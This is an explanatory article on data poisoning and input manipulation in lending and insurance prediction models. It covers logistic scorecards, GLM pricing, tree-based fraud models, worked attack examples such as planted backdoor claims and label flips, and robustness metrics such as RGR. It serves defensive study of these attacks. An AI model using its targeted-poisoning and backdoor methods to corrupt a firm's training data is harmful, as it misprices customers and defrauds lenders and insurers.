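# Data poisoning of explanatory variables in financial and insurance prediction models

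## Prediction models in lending and insurance, and how their data can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a statistical model learns from. Banks and insurers use such models to predict whether a borrower will default, how much a driver's claims will cost, or whether a claim is fraudulent. The predicted outcome is called the response. The models predict it from explanatory variables, which are facts about the customer such as income, the age of a car or the number of late payments. Someone who tampers with these variables can change who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which claims investigators examine, all without changing the model's code.

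Firms often do not control the whole chain. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, found that 75% of firms already used AI. Third parties supplied a third of the AI applications.

### A loan application

Suppose a woman applies through a broker for a £10,000 loan. She states her income, job and rent, and the broker enters them into the lender's form. The lender then buys her file from a credit bureau, a company that pools repayment records from many lenders, and checks its own records on her, perhaps from a current account or an earlier loan. Britain has three large bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to the FCA's 2023 final report on the credit information market. If the file shows late payments, another bank recorded them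 and a bureau matched them to her name before the lender bought the file.

A credit score condenses all this into one estimate of the risk that she will default. The classic method, logistic regression, multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the products to a constant to get a total z, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, the constant is −3, and the weights are 0.6 for each late payment in the past year and −0.02 for each £1,000 of income. With two late payments and an income of £30,000, her total is −2.4 and her probability of default is 8.3%. If she writes £50,000 on the form instead, the probability drops to 5.7%. Many lenders rescale the probability into points, which does not change how applicants rank.

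The lender approves her if her estimated risk is below a cut-off. It finds out whether she defaults only over the following months or years, and if it turned her down, it never finds out. When it next retrains the model, her application and its outcome become one row of the training data. A false income can therefore lower her own estimated risk on the day she applies and, after retraining, very slightly change the weight that the model puts on everybody's income.

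How soon that happens varies widely. A traditional scorecard may stay in use for years. But *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists continuous retraining as one of the conditions that set finance apart. It describes attacks that exploit this retraining by feeding in bad records a few at a time, so that the line between good and bad credit shifts gradually.

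### A motor policy

Data for a motor policy follows a similar path but involves more devices. The driver states age, address, car and expected annual mileage, often through a broker or a comparison site. The insurer adds its own claims records and data about the vehicle. Some insurers also use telematics, a box in the car or a phone app that records distance, speed and braking. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* reports the views of Edin Imsirovic, a director at the insurance rating agency AM Best, and lists telematics, credit bureaus and internet-connected devices as entry points for corrupted data.

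Insurers traditionally use a generalized linear model (GLM) to turn the variables into a price. *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (Israni, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, which multiplies estimates of claim frequency (the number of claims per year of cover) and claim severity (the average cost of a claim). In the frequency part, the weighted sum of the variables gives the logarithm of the expected number of claims, so each variable acts as a multiplier. For example, if the base rate is 0.06 claims a year, and a young driver multiplies it by 1.5 and low mileage by 0.8, the expected number is 0.072 claims. At £3,000 a claim, the expected cost is £216, to which the insurer adds expenses and a margin. If the driver in fact covers long distances, which have a multiplier of 1.2, the expected cost should be £324. Machine-learning models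 beat the GLM on most measures when Israni and colleagues compared them on two motor datasets, but the GLM remains the standard, partly because underwriters can understand it.

If the driver later reports an accident, a fraud model, commonly one built from gradient-boosted trees, may score the claim. Each tree sorts claims by a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the policy is less than 30 days old or the claim exceeds £5,000, and assigns a small positive or negative number to each group. The model adds up the numbers from perhaps several hundred trees and converts the sum into a probability of fraud. Because the conditions are thresholds, cutting a claim from £5,010 to £4,990 may change the score, while cutting it from £4,000 to £3,000 may leave it unchanged.

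The insurer can train the pricing model on a policy once the year is over and the claims are settled. It can train the fraud model on a claim only after an investigator has decided whether the claim was fraudulent. Investigators tend to look at the claims that the current model flagged, so the current model's scores help determine the next version's training data.

People with very different kinds of access can alter these variables, and some of them can reach far more records than others:

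| Where the variable comes from | Examples | Who can alter it | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant or policyholder | Income, rent, annual mileage, main driver | The customer, or someone applying in the customer's name | One record at a time |
| Broker or comparison site | The same facts, as the broker enters them | Staff who fill in or "improve" the form | All the customers of that broker |
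| Credit bureau | Late payments, defaults, balances | Lenders that report to the bureau, bureau staff, an intruder | Many lenders at once |
| Telematics device | Distance, speed, braking | The driver, the device supplier, an intruder | One car, or the supplier's whole fleet |
| Internal database | Past claims, account turnover | Employees, contractors, software suppliers, an intruder | Potentially every record |

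Customers need the least skill to corrupt the data, because they only have to fill in the form differently. *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, examines whether credit decisions stay the same when applicants slightly adjust the finances they report.

### Level and rank

Every prediction has a level, which is its size, and a rank, which is its position when all predictions are ordered by size. Corrupted data can distort either one without affecting the other.

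A lender that approves the safest 70% of its applicants needs only to rank them by risk. If every estimated probability of default doubled, the same people would get loans. If the lender instead approves applicants below a fixed probability of default, say 10%, the ranking still determines their order, but the level of the estimates determines how many are approved. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random borrower who defaults than to a random borrower who repays. Doubling every estimate would not change the AUC.

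Premiums depend on the level of predicted losses, so an insurer whose predictions are all 20% too low may lose money even if it ranks its customers correctly. Loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad, also depend on the level of predictions. On £100 million of loans, if the bank expects to lose half of what a defaulter owes, an average default probability of 4% calls for a provision of £2 million. If corrupted data lower the average to 3%, the bank sets aside only £1.5 million, and the ranking of borrowers may not change to reveal the error. Corrupted data can also change the ranking without changing the total provision. If two applicants for equal loans swap predicted default probabilities, the provision stays the same but the bank lends to the wrong person.

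Even on uncorrupted data, a model can also be much better at ranking cases than at predicting their levels. In *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a linear model of salary growth among a bank's employees scored 0.89 on a rank-based accuracy measure but explained only 40% of the variation in the actual values. The two scores are not directly comparable, since a random ordering would score about 0.5 on the rank measure. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, checked ranks and levels separately on credit and fraud data and found that small changes to the inputs harmed both.

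### Training data and scored data

In its standard terminology for attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "data poisoning" only for the training stage, when an attacker inserts or modifies records that the model will learn from. Security researchers use "evasion" for altering the data that a finished model scores, which can more plainly be called input manipulation.

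Input manipulation changes the predictions for the records the attacker altered, and correcting those records fixes the predictions. Poisoning changes the model itself, which can then misprice customers whose own data are accurate. The error lasts until the firm retrains the model on clean data or restores an older version.

Writers on finance often use "poisoning" for the corruption of either training data or input data. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, counts it as data poisoning when fraudsters feed misleading information to credit-scoring models. Ncontracts, a vendor of compliance software, applies the term to corrupted "training or input data". The U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* says that poisoning, data leakage and attacks on data integrity can occur at any stage of development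 and the supply chain.

Research on measurement also uses the term "data poisoning" loosely. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* names data poisoning as a main security risk, but its test swaps the top and bottom 5% of the input values of an already trained model. Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026), in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, likewise train their models on 700 German loan records and then alter the inputs of 300 others. Such tests measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to its inputs. They do not show what a lender's model would have learned from corrupted records, because none were used in training.

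### False variables, false responses and honest mistakes

An attacker may falsify the explanatory variables in the training data, the response, or both. For example, an income may be inflated, or an employee may mark a defaulted loan as repaid. Zeng and colleagues call the first kind feature-level poisoning and the second label-level poisoning, after the machine-learning terms for explanatory variable ("feature") and response ("label").

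NIST calls an attack "clean-label" when the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels, and considers this a realistic assumption where the labelling happens elsewhere. Lending fits that description fairly well, because the applicant reports the income and the lender records any default. But borrowers can still influence the labels. A ring of borrowers could take out small loans under invented profiles and repay every one, so that each label would be accurate but chosen by the ring.

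Data is often wrong without anyone having tampered with it. The FCA found that British credit bureaus held inconsistent figures for the number of defaults on people's accounts, the Denbighshire Free Press reported. In 2026 the FCA consulted on rules that would require firms to report to designated bureaus, share more accurate data and handle corrections better. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) studied such faults by adding missing values, noise, outliers and wrong labels to loan data and testing ten common models.

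A single record rarely shows whether someone lied or mistyped, but the direction of errors across many records can help. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) compared deliberate attacks on peer-to-peer loan models with random noise, and restricted the changes to variables that could plausibly change. Two attacks that used the model's gradients, which give the direction in which each variable moves the prediction, reduced the number of predicted defaults. For logistic regression, the number fell by about 7%, from 17,232 to 15,947. Noise raised the number of predicted defaults for all three models. These results come from one loan dataset, and a borrower who exaggerates income by guesswork is not computing gradients. Still, errors that mostly favor the applicant deserve more suspicion than errors that fall both ways.

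### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack makes a model worse overall. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) calls it indiscriminate. An extortionist with access to an insurer's policy database might shuffle the vehicle ages just before the insurer refits its GLM. The new model would show almost no link between vehicle age and claims, so vehicle age would barely affect premiums. According to NIST, ordinary performance metrics usually reveal such attacks because the damage is so large.

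A targeted attack changes the predictions for chosen people or cases without changing the others. A loan applicant with a poor record might have accomplices plant a handful of training records that resemble his own application, so that the retrained model rates him as safe. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that five poisoned rows in a credit dataset flipped the prediction for 97% of the chosen cases when the model was CatBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, and that a single row flipped 20%. With logistic regression, five rows flipped only 5%. This is probably because trees can fit a small region around a few records, while logistic regression uses one set of weights for everybody, and a handful of rows hardly changes those weights.

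A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the model gives a chosen output whenever the pattern appears. For example, a repair garage could submit a few dozen claims that are genuine except for a false odometer reading ending in 777, all with the same towing firm. Investigators clear the claims because they are otherwise genuine, and the retrained fraud model learns to associate the combination with honest claims. The garage then puts the pattern on its fraudulent claims. NIST notes that a backdoor requires control of both the training data and the data that the model later scores. A garage that submits claims all year has partial control of both. Zeng and colleagues describe another route, in which several institutions train a credit or fraud model together without pooling their customers' records, and one participant inserts the pattern through its contribution.

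## Theory: how corrupted variables shift predictions and ranks

### False values in a trained model

A trained linear model has fixed weights, so changing variable j by an amount d changes the weighted total by d times the weight of j, whatever the other variables are. In the loan example above, income had a weight of −0.02 for each £1,000, so an applicant who overstates her income by £20,000 lowers her total by 0.4. The effect on her probability of default depends on her original total. In that example, her original total was −2.4 and her probability fell by 2.6 percentage points, but with an original total of −4 it would fall only from 1.8% to 1.2%. In a claim-frequency GLM, by contrast, a given false statement changes expected claims by the same percentage for any customer.

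Her rank changes only if the next applicant above her is less than 0.4 ahead. With five applicants whose totals are a full point apart, the false income changes no ranks. In a batch of 10,000, neighbouring totals may be a thousandth of a point apart, so she may overtake hundreds of people. The decision on her loan still changes only if the cut-off lies between her totals with and without the false income.

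Suppose that a fault in a broker's software adds £20,000 to every income. All the totals fall by 0.4 and the ranking stays the same. A lender that approves the safest 70% would still approve the same people, but one with a fixed cut-off of 10% would unknowingly accept people whose true probability of default is as high as 14.2%.

Raising every income by 10% can change the ranking, because it lowers high earners' totals by more. An applicant with £100,000 and two late payments has a total of −3.80, and one with £41,000 and no late payments has −3.82, so the lower earner ranks as slightly safer. After the increase, the totals are −4.00 and −3.90, and the higher earner ranks as safer.

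### Random errors in training data

False values in the training data change the weights themselves. Random error is the mildest version. In least-squares regression on one variable x, the slope is the covariance of x with the response, divided by the variance of x. Suppose the recorded value is x plus an error that averages zero and has no connection with x or the response. The covariance stays the same on average, but the variance in the denominator grows, so in a large sample the slope shrinks by the factor

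var(x) / (var(x) + var(error)).

If true incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000 and the errors have a standard deviation of £10,000, the attenuation factor is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8, so the model's coefficient on income is only 80% of its true value. Logistic regression behaves similarly, but the formula is only approximate for it.

With a single variable, shrinkage preserves the ranking of accurately recorded customers but pulls predictions towards the average, so the model underprices high risks and overprices low ones. With several variables, the ranking can change too. If people with low incomes also tend to have more late payments, a model with noisy incomes will shift some weight from income to late payments, which penalizes a high earner who once forgot a bill.

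If the lender's future applicants misstate their incomes in the same random way, the shrunken weight is the correct one for predicting from the incomes they report. Shrinkage harms predictions when the training data are noisier than the data the model later scores, as they would be if someone had corrupted only the historical records.

### One extreme value

An attacker can do far more with one well-chosen error than with many random ones. Suppose x and the response y are both 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five training records. Both means are 3. The squared deviations of x sum to 10, as do the products of the x and y deviations, so the slope is 10/10 = 1 and every prediction is exact.

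Someone now changes the last x from 5 to 15. The mean of x rises to 5, and the deviations from it are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 10. The squares of these deviations add up to 130, and their products with the y deviations (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2) add up to 8 + 3 + 0 − 1 + 20 = 30. The slope is therefore 30/130 = 0.231. A least-squares line passes through both means, so the intercept is 3 − 0.231 × 5 = 1.846. For the five clean cases, the model now predicts 2.08, 2.31, 2.54, 2.77 and 3.00. The order is still correct, but the total has fallen from 15 to 12.69. An insurer that charged these amounts would collect 15% too little overall and charge its safest customer more than double the correct amount.

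If the last x becomes −5 instead, the mean of x is 1, the squares add up to 50 and the products to −10. The slope is −0.2, and the predictions are 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2. Their ranking is completely reversed, but their total is 13.00, closer to the truth than after the change to 15, so an insurer that checked only its total premium would consider this the smaller problem. The damage from the change to 15 would show up in a robustness score that compares values, such as R*², but not in one that compares only ranks, such as Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR).

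Statisticians measure a record's potential influence by its leverage, which is how far the fitted value at that record would move if its own response rose by 1. With one variable, leverage equals 1/n plus the record's share of the total squared deviation of x from its mean. The last record's leverage is 0.60 in the clean data and 0.97 when its x is 15. The maximum leverage is 1, where the fitted line passes through the record.

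An attacker who can change the response can move the fitted line arbitrarily far with one record. In the clean data, raising the last y from 5 to 15 triples the slope, and each further increase of 5 adds 1 to the slope. Changing the last record to x = 100 and y = −1,000 gives a slope of −10.3, and the attacker can reach any other slope in the same way. The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of records that an attacker must corrupt to move its estimate arbitrarily far. This share is about half for a median, while for least squares a single record is enough, however large the dataset.

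An attacker who can change only x is more constrained. In the example, setting the last x to v gives a slope of 2v/(0.8v² − 4v + 10), which stays between −0.21 and 1.21. Any negative v makes the slope negative and reverses the whole ranking. The slope is lowest at about v = −3.5 and moves back toward zero as v becomes more negative, reaching −0.05 at v = −50. The total of the five predictions stays between 12.5 and 17.5.

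Ridge regression limits how large poisoning can make a model's weights. It adds a penalty to least squares, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose all responses lie between 0 and 1. A model with zero weights that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. The fitted model minimizes the error plus the penalty, so its penalty cannot exceed 0.25, and no weight can be larger than 0.5/√λ, whatever the attacker does to the explanatory variables. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that also depends on the clean data, because clean records constrain the weights more if they vary in every direction. (The theorem refers to the largest singular value of the clean data, a measure of this variation, but the proof uses the smallest, and its last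 step requires the smallest to be at least √λ.) Loan defaults meet the condition on the responses because they are coded 0 or 1. Claim costs meet it only if the insurer caps and rescales them.

### Why limiting large residuals does not help

A residual is the difference between the actual response and the prediction. Many robust methods reduce the influence of records with large residuals. Least absolute deviations minimizes the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals. Huber regression squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Both work well against false responses. If the last y is 15 instead of 5, least absolute deviations still returns the correct slope of 1.

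These methods fail against a false x with high leverage because its residual is small. After x is changed to 15, the least-squares line passes within 0.31 of the corrupted record. The correct record at x = 4 has a residual of 1.23, so a method that discounts records with large residuals would discount the wrong one. Least absolute deviations also fails. The correct line, y = x, misses the corrupted record by 10. A line through that record and the correct one at x = 2 misses the other three by only 3.08 in total, so the method selects this line, whose slope is again 0.231.

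Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall the classical result that corrupting both the explanatory variables and the response of a single record can move the coefficient estimates of Huber regression or least absolute deviations without limit. They therefore filter the data by its explanatory variables first, removing records until the rest vary by roughly the same amount in every direction, and then run an ordinary robust regression on the remaining records. If an attacker has corrupted a share ε of the records, the error of the filtered Huber method grows no faster than ε^(3/4), apart from ordinary sampling error.

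This guarantee assumes that the clean explanatory variables have a known covariance and not too many extreme values, and that the random part of the response does not depend on the explanatory variables. If the covariance is unknown but bounded, the error may grow as √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of the data. When ε is 1%, √ε is 10%, ten times the corrupted share. Lenders and insurers meet these conditions only in part. They can take logarithms of incomes to reduce extreme values, but claim costs vary more for risky drivers than for safe ones, which breaks the independence assumption, and default is a yes-or-no outcome that a linear regression does not describe well. Filtering can also remove honest customers, such as a taxi driver whose mileage is an outlier among private motorists but whose record the insurer needs to price taxis.

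### Why trees suffer more from swaps than from extremes

A decision tree splits data using only the order of a variable's values, so raising the highest value from 15 to 1,500 does not change how the tree can divide the data.

A tree can keep splitting the five records until each has its own group, with thresholds halfway between neighbouring values. When the last x becomes 15, the top threshold moves from 4.5 to 9.5. A clean case at x = 5 now falls in the same group as x = 4, so the tree predicts 4 for it instead of 5. The other predictions do not change. Even the corrupted value of −5, which reversed the least-squares ranking, changes only the tree's prediction at x = 5.

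Swapping values is more harmful. If the first and last records exchange their x values, so that x = 5 goes with y = 1 and x = 1 with y = 5, the tree predicts 5 for the safest case and 1 for the riskiest. The swap changes neither the set of x values nor the total prediction, so a search for outliers or a check on the total would not detect it.

| Change to the training data | Least-squares predictions for x = 1 to 5 | Total | Tree predictions for x = 1 to 5 | Total |
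|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 |
| Last x becomes 15 | 2.08, 2.31, 2.54, 2.77, 3.00 | 12.69 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 14 |
| Last x becomes −5 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 | 13 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 14 |
| First and last x swapped | 4.2, 3.6, 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 | 15 | 5, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 15 |

In practice, gradient-boosted trees usually require several records in each group, so a single swap would matter less than it does here. Their insensitivity to extreme values does not protect them from every attack, since the five planted rows flipped most of the targeted CatBoost predictions.

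### The attacker's task as a two-level optimization

The formula gives the slope after the attacker picks v and the model is refitted to the altered data. If the insurer rejects any x outside the range from 1 to 5, the attacker can't use 15 or −5 but can still set the last x to 1. This reduces the slope to 0.294, almost as low as with 15. Every value in the altered record looks normal by itself, and only the combination of a low x with a high y is odd.

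Researchers write the general problem in the same two levels. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, let the attacker add q records with fixed responses and choose their explanatory variables X, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- Upper level: choose X to maximize Loss(clean data, b*).
- Lower level: b* minimizes Loss(clean data and planted records, b) + λ‖b‖².

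b stands for the model's weights and ‖b‖² for the sum of their squares. The loss is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome. The attacker wants the model to do badly on genuine records, but the model learns from genuine and planted records together. For a targeted attack, the upper level would instead minimize the predicted risk of one chosen applicant.

The problem is difficult because every candidate X leads to a different b*. The usual approach replaces the lower-level problem with the condition that the gradient of its loss is zero, which holds exactly when the weights are optimal. The attacker can then search over X and b together, subject to that condition. The resulting problem has many local optima, and finding the best attack with certainty is very hard. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues included categorical variables such as region, a commercial solver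 could find the optimum only for a toy problem with one planted record and at most two variables of each type.

Attackers do not need to find the optimal attack, however. Costa and colleagues ran a local search from five random starting points on eight public datasets, and it took under a second on average for seven of them. On a dataset of banknote measurements, planting about 20 records among some 410 genuine ones reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points, and planting 20% reduced it by 29 points. On a breast cancer dataset, planting 5% reduced accuracy by only 1.4 points. None of the datasets concerns lending, and the search used all the training data, which an ordinary loan applicant would not have.

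The experiments fixed the responses of the planted records, labelling half positive and half negative. A ring of borrowers could produce the same split in lending data by repaying some loans and defaulting on others, although each planted loan would take months to mature.

Costa and colleagues also prove that, whatever the attacker plants, the penalty keeps the length of the weight vector below √(N ln 2/(2λ)), where N is the total number of records. A model could stay within this limit and still be ruined. With 10,000 records and λ = 1, the limit is 59, whereas the largest weight in the loan example was 0.6 per late payment, or 6 if the variable runs from 0 to 10 late payments and the lender rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

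### More variables give the attacker more room

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that one planted record can force a linear or logistic regression to adopt any weights the attacker chooses, if the model has no regularization penalty and the record can contain any numbers. At those weights, the honest records have a combined gradient that would normally move the model away. The attacker plants a record with exactly the opposite gradient, so the total is zero, and because the loss is convex, the chosen weights minimize it. The record may need absurd values, such as an income in the trillions, which a range check on the application form would reject. The assumption that a record can contain any numbers therefore does not hold for loan and insurance data at firms that validate their inputs.

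Hoang's main theorem covers models trained with a defence. Training replaces the average of the records' gradients with either a clipped mean, which shortens any gradient above a set length, or a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. With H honest records, P planted ones and D weights, the attacker can still make training stop at any chosen model if D is at least 169H²/P². When D is large, the gradient of a random honest record is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model should move, so it contributes little. The attacker can point the gradients of all the planted records in the same direction, which makes each planted record about √D times as effective as an honest one.

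The theorem also assumes at least 1,024 weights, so it does not cover a scorecard with 20 variables, which has far fewer. It requires at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest records, or about 44.5 million for a model with 1,024 weights. By the condition on D, an attacker would then have to plant some 18 million records. Under a variant for smaller datasets, an attacker would have to plant about 1.9 million loans among a million honest ones. Finally, the honest explanatory variables must be isotropic, meaning that their distribution looks the same from every direction. Income, rent and arrears violate this condition because they are correlated, and yes-or-no variables such as home ownership always violate it.

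In simulations with 5,000 honest records, Hoang found that adding variables first improved the models and then made them worse, and that the best number of variables fell as the number of attackers rose. Two attackers were enough to seriously harm a linear regression trained with a trimmed mean. These attackers altered the gradients directly and by very large amounts, so the counts do not carry over to loan applications. The broader lesson about limiting the number of variables may still apply, because a lender that drops a barely useful variable loses little accuracy and removes one more number that someone could falsify.

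### Which data resist poisoning

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines why the same attacks badly damage models trained on some datasets and barely affect others, and solves one simple case exactly. Two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution on a single variable, with the same standard deviation. The attacker can add a limited share of records anywhere between −u and u, and training sets a threshold and which side of it counts as positive. The best attack uses only positives at −u and negatives at u. With enough of these records, the model reverses direction, as the regression did when the last x became −5. If the class means are two standard deviations apart, this reversal raises the error rate from 15.9% to 84.1%. With too few records to reverse the model, the attack only shifts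 the threshold.

Poisoning therefore does less damage when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker is limited to a narrow range of values. Lenders can narrow that range with input checks, but they can do little about the separation or spread of the classes, since many borrowers who default looked much like borrowers who repaid. Loan data also violate the theorem's assumptions, because defaults are much rarer than repayments and credit models use many variables that are not normally distributed.

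Suya and colleagues prove a looser bound that holds for any distribution, provided the loss is convex and is at least 1 for each misclassified case. The error rate after the best attack is then at most the clean model's average loss plus the planted share times the loss on the most extreme permitted record. Loan data can meet these conditions, but a low bound on the error rate does not ensure a useful ranking or constrain the level of the predicted probabilities. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that approves everybody has an error rate of only 5% but cannot rank them.

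The experiments are consistent with the theory. With 3% planted records, the best attacks raised the error rate of logistic regression by 33 percentage points on the Enron spam dataset but by only 2.5 points, from 20.1%, on the Adult census data. The small increase is mildly reassuring because the census data are the closest of the datasets to a loan file. However, Suya and colleagues compared these results with measures of separation calculated only on cases that the clean model classified correctly. When they included all test cases, the measures for the census data matched the high final error rate but not the small increase.

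### How many changed responses flip one prediction

An attacker may control only the responses (labels), leaving the explanatory variables unchanged. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how many labels someone must change to flip the prediction for one chosen case. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

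The theorem applies to yes-or-no outcomes such as default or fraud. It covers a linear credit scorecard but not premiums or boosted trees. It does not protect against attacks, because NP-completeness concerns the difficulty of finding the exact minimum in the hardest instances, and an attacker could settle for a small number that works.

For that reason Gupta and colleagues also computed lower and upper bounds. On a loan dataset with 11,200 training records, the bounds averaged 111 and 3,548 changes, or 1% and 32% of the data. An attack can succeed with fewer changes than the lower bound, because the minimum is defined to count every training record on which a linear classifier disagrees with the original responses. That includes the many loan records the classifier would get wrong without any attack. An earlier method that uses knowledge of the lender's model found a solution for 60% of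 the loan cases, with an average of 42 changes, or 0.4% of the data. After retraining, its solutions succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 93% for the larger sets. An employee who can edit 42 repayment records thus has a real chance of getting a particular applicant approved.

### When poisoning must be detectable

Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that a successful backdoor always leaves statistical evidence. Their test needs a reference dataset known to be clean. For a new record, it lists the responses that are plausible given the clean data and those plausible given the suspect data, and raises an alarm if the two lists have nothing in common. A response is plausible if more than a small share ε of comparison records fit at least as badly as the new record would with that response. If the two datasets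 were independent and each was exchangeable, meaning that the order of its records didn't matter, the chance of an alarm would be at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% for ε = 0.05.

In the earlier example of the repair garage's backdoor, the clean data might rule out "honest" for a fraudulent claim with the planted pattern, while the poisoned data leave "honest" as the only plausible answer. The two lists of plausible answers would then not overlap, and the test would raise an alarm. But the theorem covers only attacks that are "effective" in roughly this sense, so its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If the clean data left both "honest" and "fraud" plausible, the backdoor could still change the decision without raising an alarm. Such borderline cases are common in credit and fraud data, where the explanatory variables rarely determine the outcome.

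Other assumptions also fit lending and insurance poorly. The theorem requires a response with a limited set of possible values, so it applies to default and fraud but not to claim costs. It covers attackers who alter existing records, but Esfandiari and colleagues exclude those who add new ones, as the garage and a ring of borrowers would. Exchangeability fails when default rates move with the economy or when a lender changes its approval rules. Few firms have a set of past records they can be sure nobody has altered.

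The tests used only images. On a standard set of small photographs, the method missed 1.2% of the poisoned images and raised false alarms on 1.6% of the clean ones. At the same rates, an insurer with 100,000 claims, 100 of them poisoned, would catch about 99 of the poisoned claims but would also have to investigate about 1,600 clean ones.

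## How robustness metrics compare predictions before and after corruption

A robustness metric measures, as a single number, how much predictions for the same cases differ before and after the data are corrupted. Rank Graduation Robustness (RGR) compares only the order of the predictions, while R*² compares their values. Both come from a group of statisticians around Paolo Giudici at the University of Pavia, who call their family of metrics SAFE, for security, accuracy, fairness and explainability.

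### Building RGR from three curves

RGR starts from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. The curve plots the running total of people's incomes, from poorest to richest. RGR replaces the incomes with the predictions made before the corruption. For the clean regression above, these predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The dual Lorenz curve plots the running totals from the highest prediction to the lowest, which are 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15.

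The concordance curve, which Giudici and Emanuela Raffinetti proposed in 2011, also adds up the old predictions, but in the order of the new ones. Suppose misstated data lower the fifth case's prediction from 5 to 1.5. The order of the cases from lowest to highest new prediction is then 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. Each case's old prediction equals its number, so the curve adds the old predictions in that order too.

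| Cases added | Lorenz curve | Concordance curve | Dual Lorenz curve | Dual minus concordance | Dual minus Lorenz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | | 14 | 20 |

The concordance curve can never leave the area between the Lorenz curve and its dual. RGR is the part of that area that lies between the dual and the concordance curve, as a share of the whole, so here it is 14/20 = 0.70. (The published definitions divide all the totals by 15 so that the curves end at 1, but this cancels out.)

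Giudici and Raffinetti (2024), in *RGA*, give a shorter formula that needs no curves. In terms of old and new predictions, it is

RGR = (S − S_min) / (S_max − S_min).

S is the sum of each old prediction multiplied by its case's position in the new order, counting from the lowest. S_max is the same sum with the old predictions in rising order, and S_min is the sum with them in falling order. In the example, S_max is 55, S_min is 35, and S is 1×1 + 2×5 + 3×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 49, so RGR is again 14/20. If corruption instead swaps the predictions for cases 1 and 5, S is 1×5 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×1 = 39 and RGR is 4/20 = 0.20.

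Raffinetti first published the formula in 2023 as a measure of accuracy, Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA), which uses the actual outcomes where RGR uses the predictions made before corruption. Golnoosh Babaei, Giudici and Raffinetti extended it in *A Rank Graduation Box for SAFE AI* (2025). According to *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, they saw that the formula could compare any two sets of predictions, including those made before and after a cyber attack altered the explanatory variables.

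### What the score means

RGR is 1 if the new predictions put the cases in the same order as the old ones, and 0 if they exactly reverse it. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues, 2025) shows that no other order gives either score. A lender that randomly shuffled its predictions among its applicants would get 0.5 on average, so an RGR of 0.5 is a very bad result.

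Trees often give several cases the same prediction. Giudici and Raffinetti deal with these ties by replacing the tied cases' old predictions with their average. When the last x in the training data became 15, the tree above predicted 4 for both of the last two cases. Their old predictions, 4 and 5, both become 4.5 in the sum, and RGR is 0.975. By the same rule, a retrained model that gives every case the same prediction scores 0.5. If the old model gave every case the same prediction, S_max equals S_min and RGR is undefined.

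RGR is closely related to the AUC. Giudici and Raffinetti prove that RGA equals the AUC when the outcome is binary. Suppose a model ranks five borrowers from safest to riskiest, and the third and fifth default. With outcomes of 0 and 1, S is 3 + 5 = 8, S_max is 4 + 5 = 9 and S_min is 1 + 2 = 3, so RGA is (8 − 3)/(9 − 3) = 5/6. The AUC is the share of defaulter-repayer pairs that the model ranks correctly, which is also five out of six. RGR is calculated in much the same way, but with the old predictions in place of the defaults. If the old model issued only yes-or-no decisions, RGR would be the AUC of the new predictions with those decisions as the outcomes.

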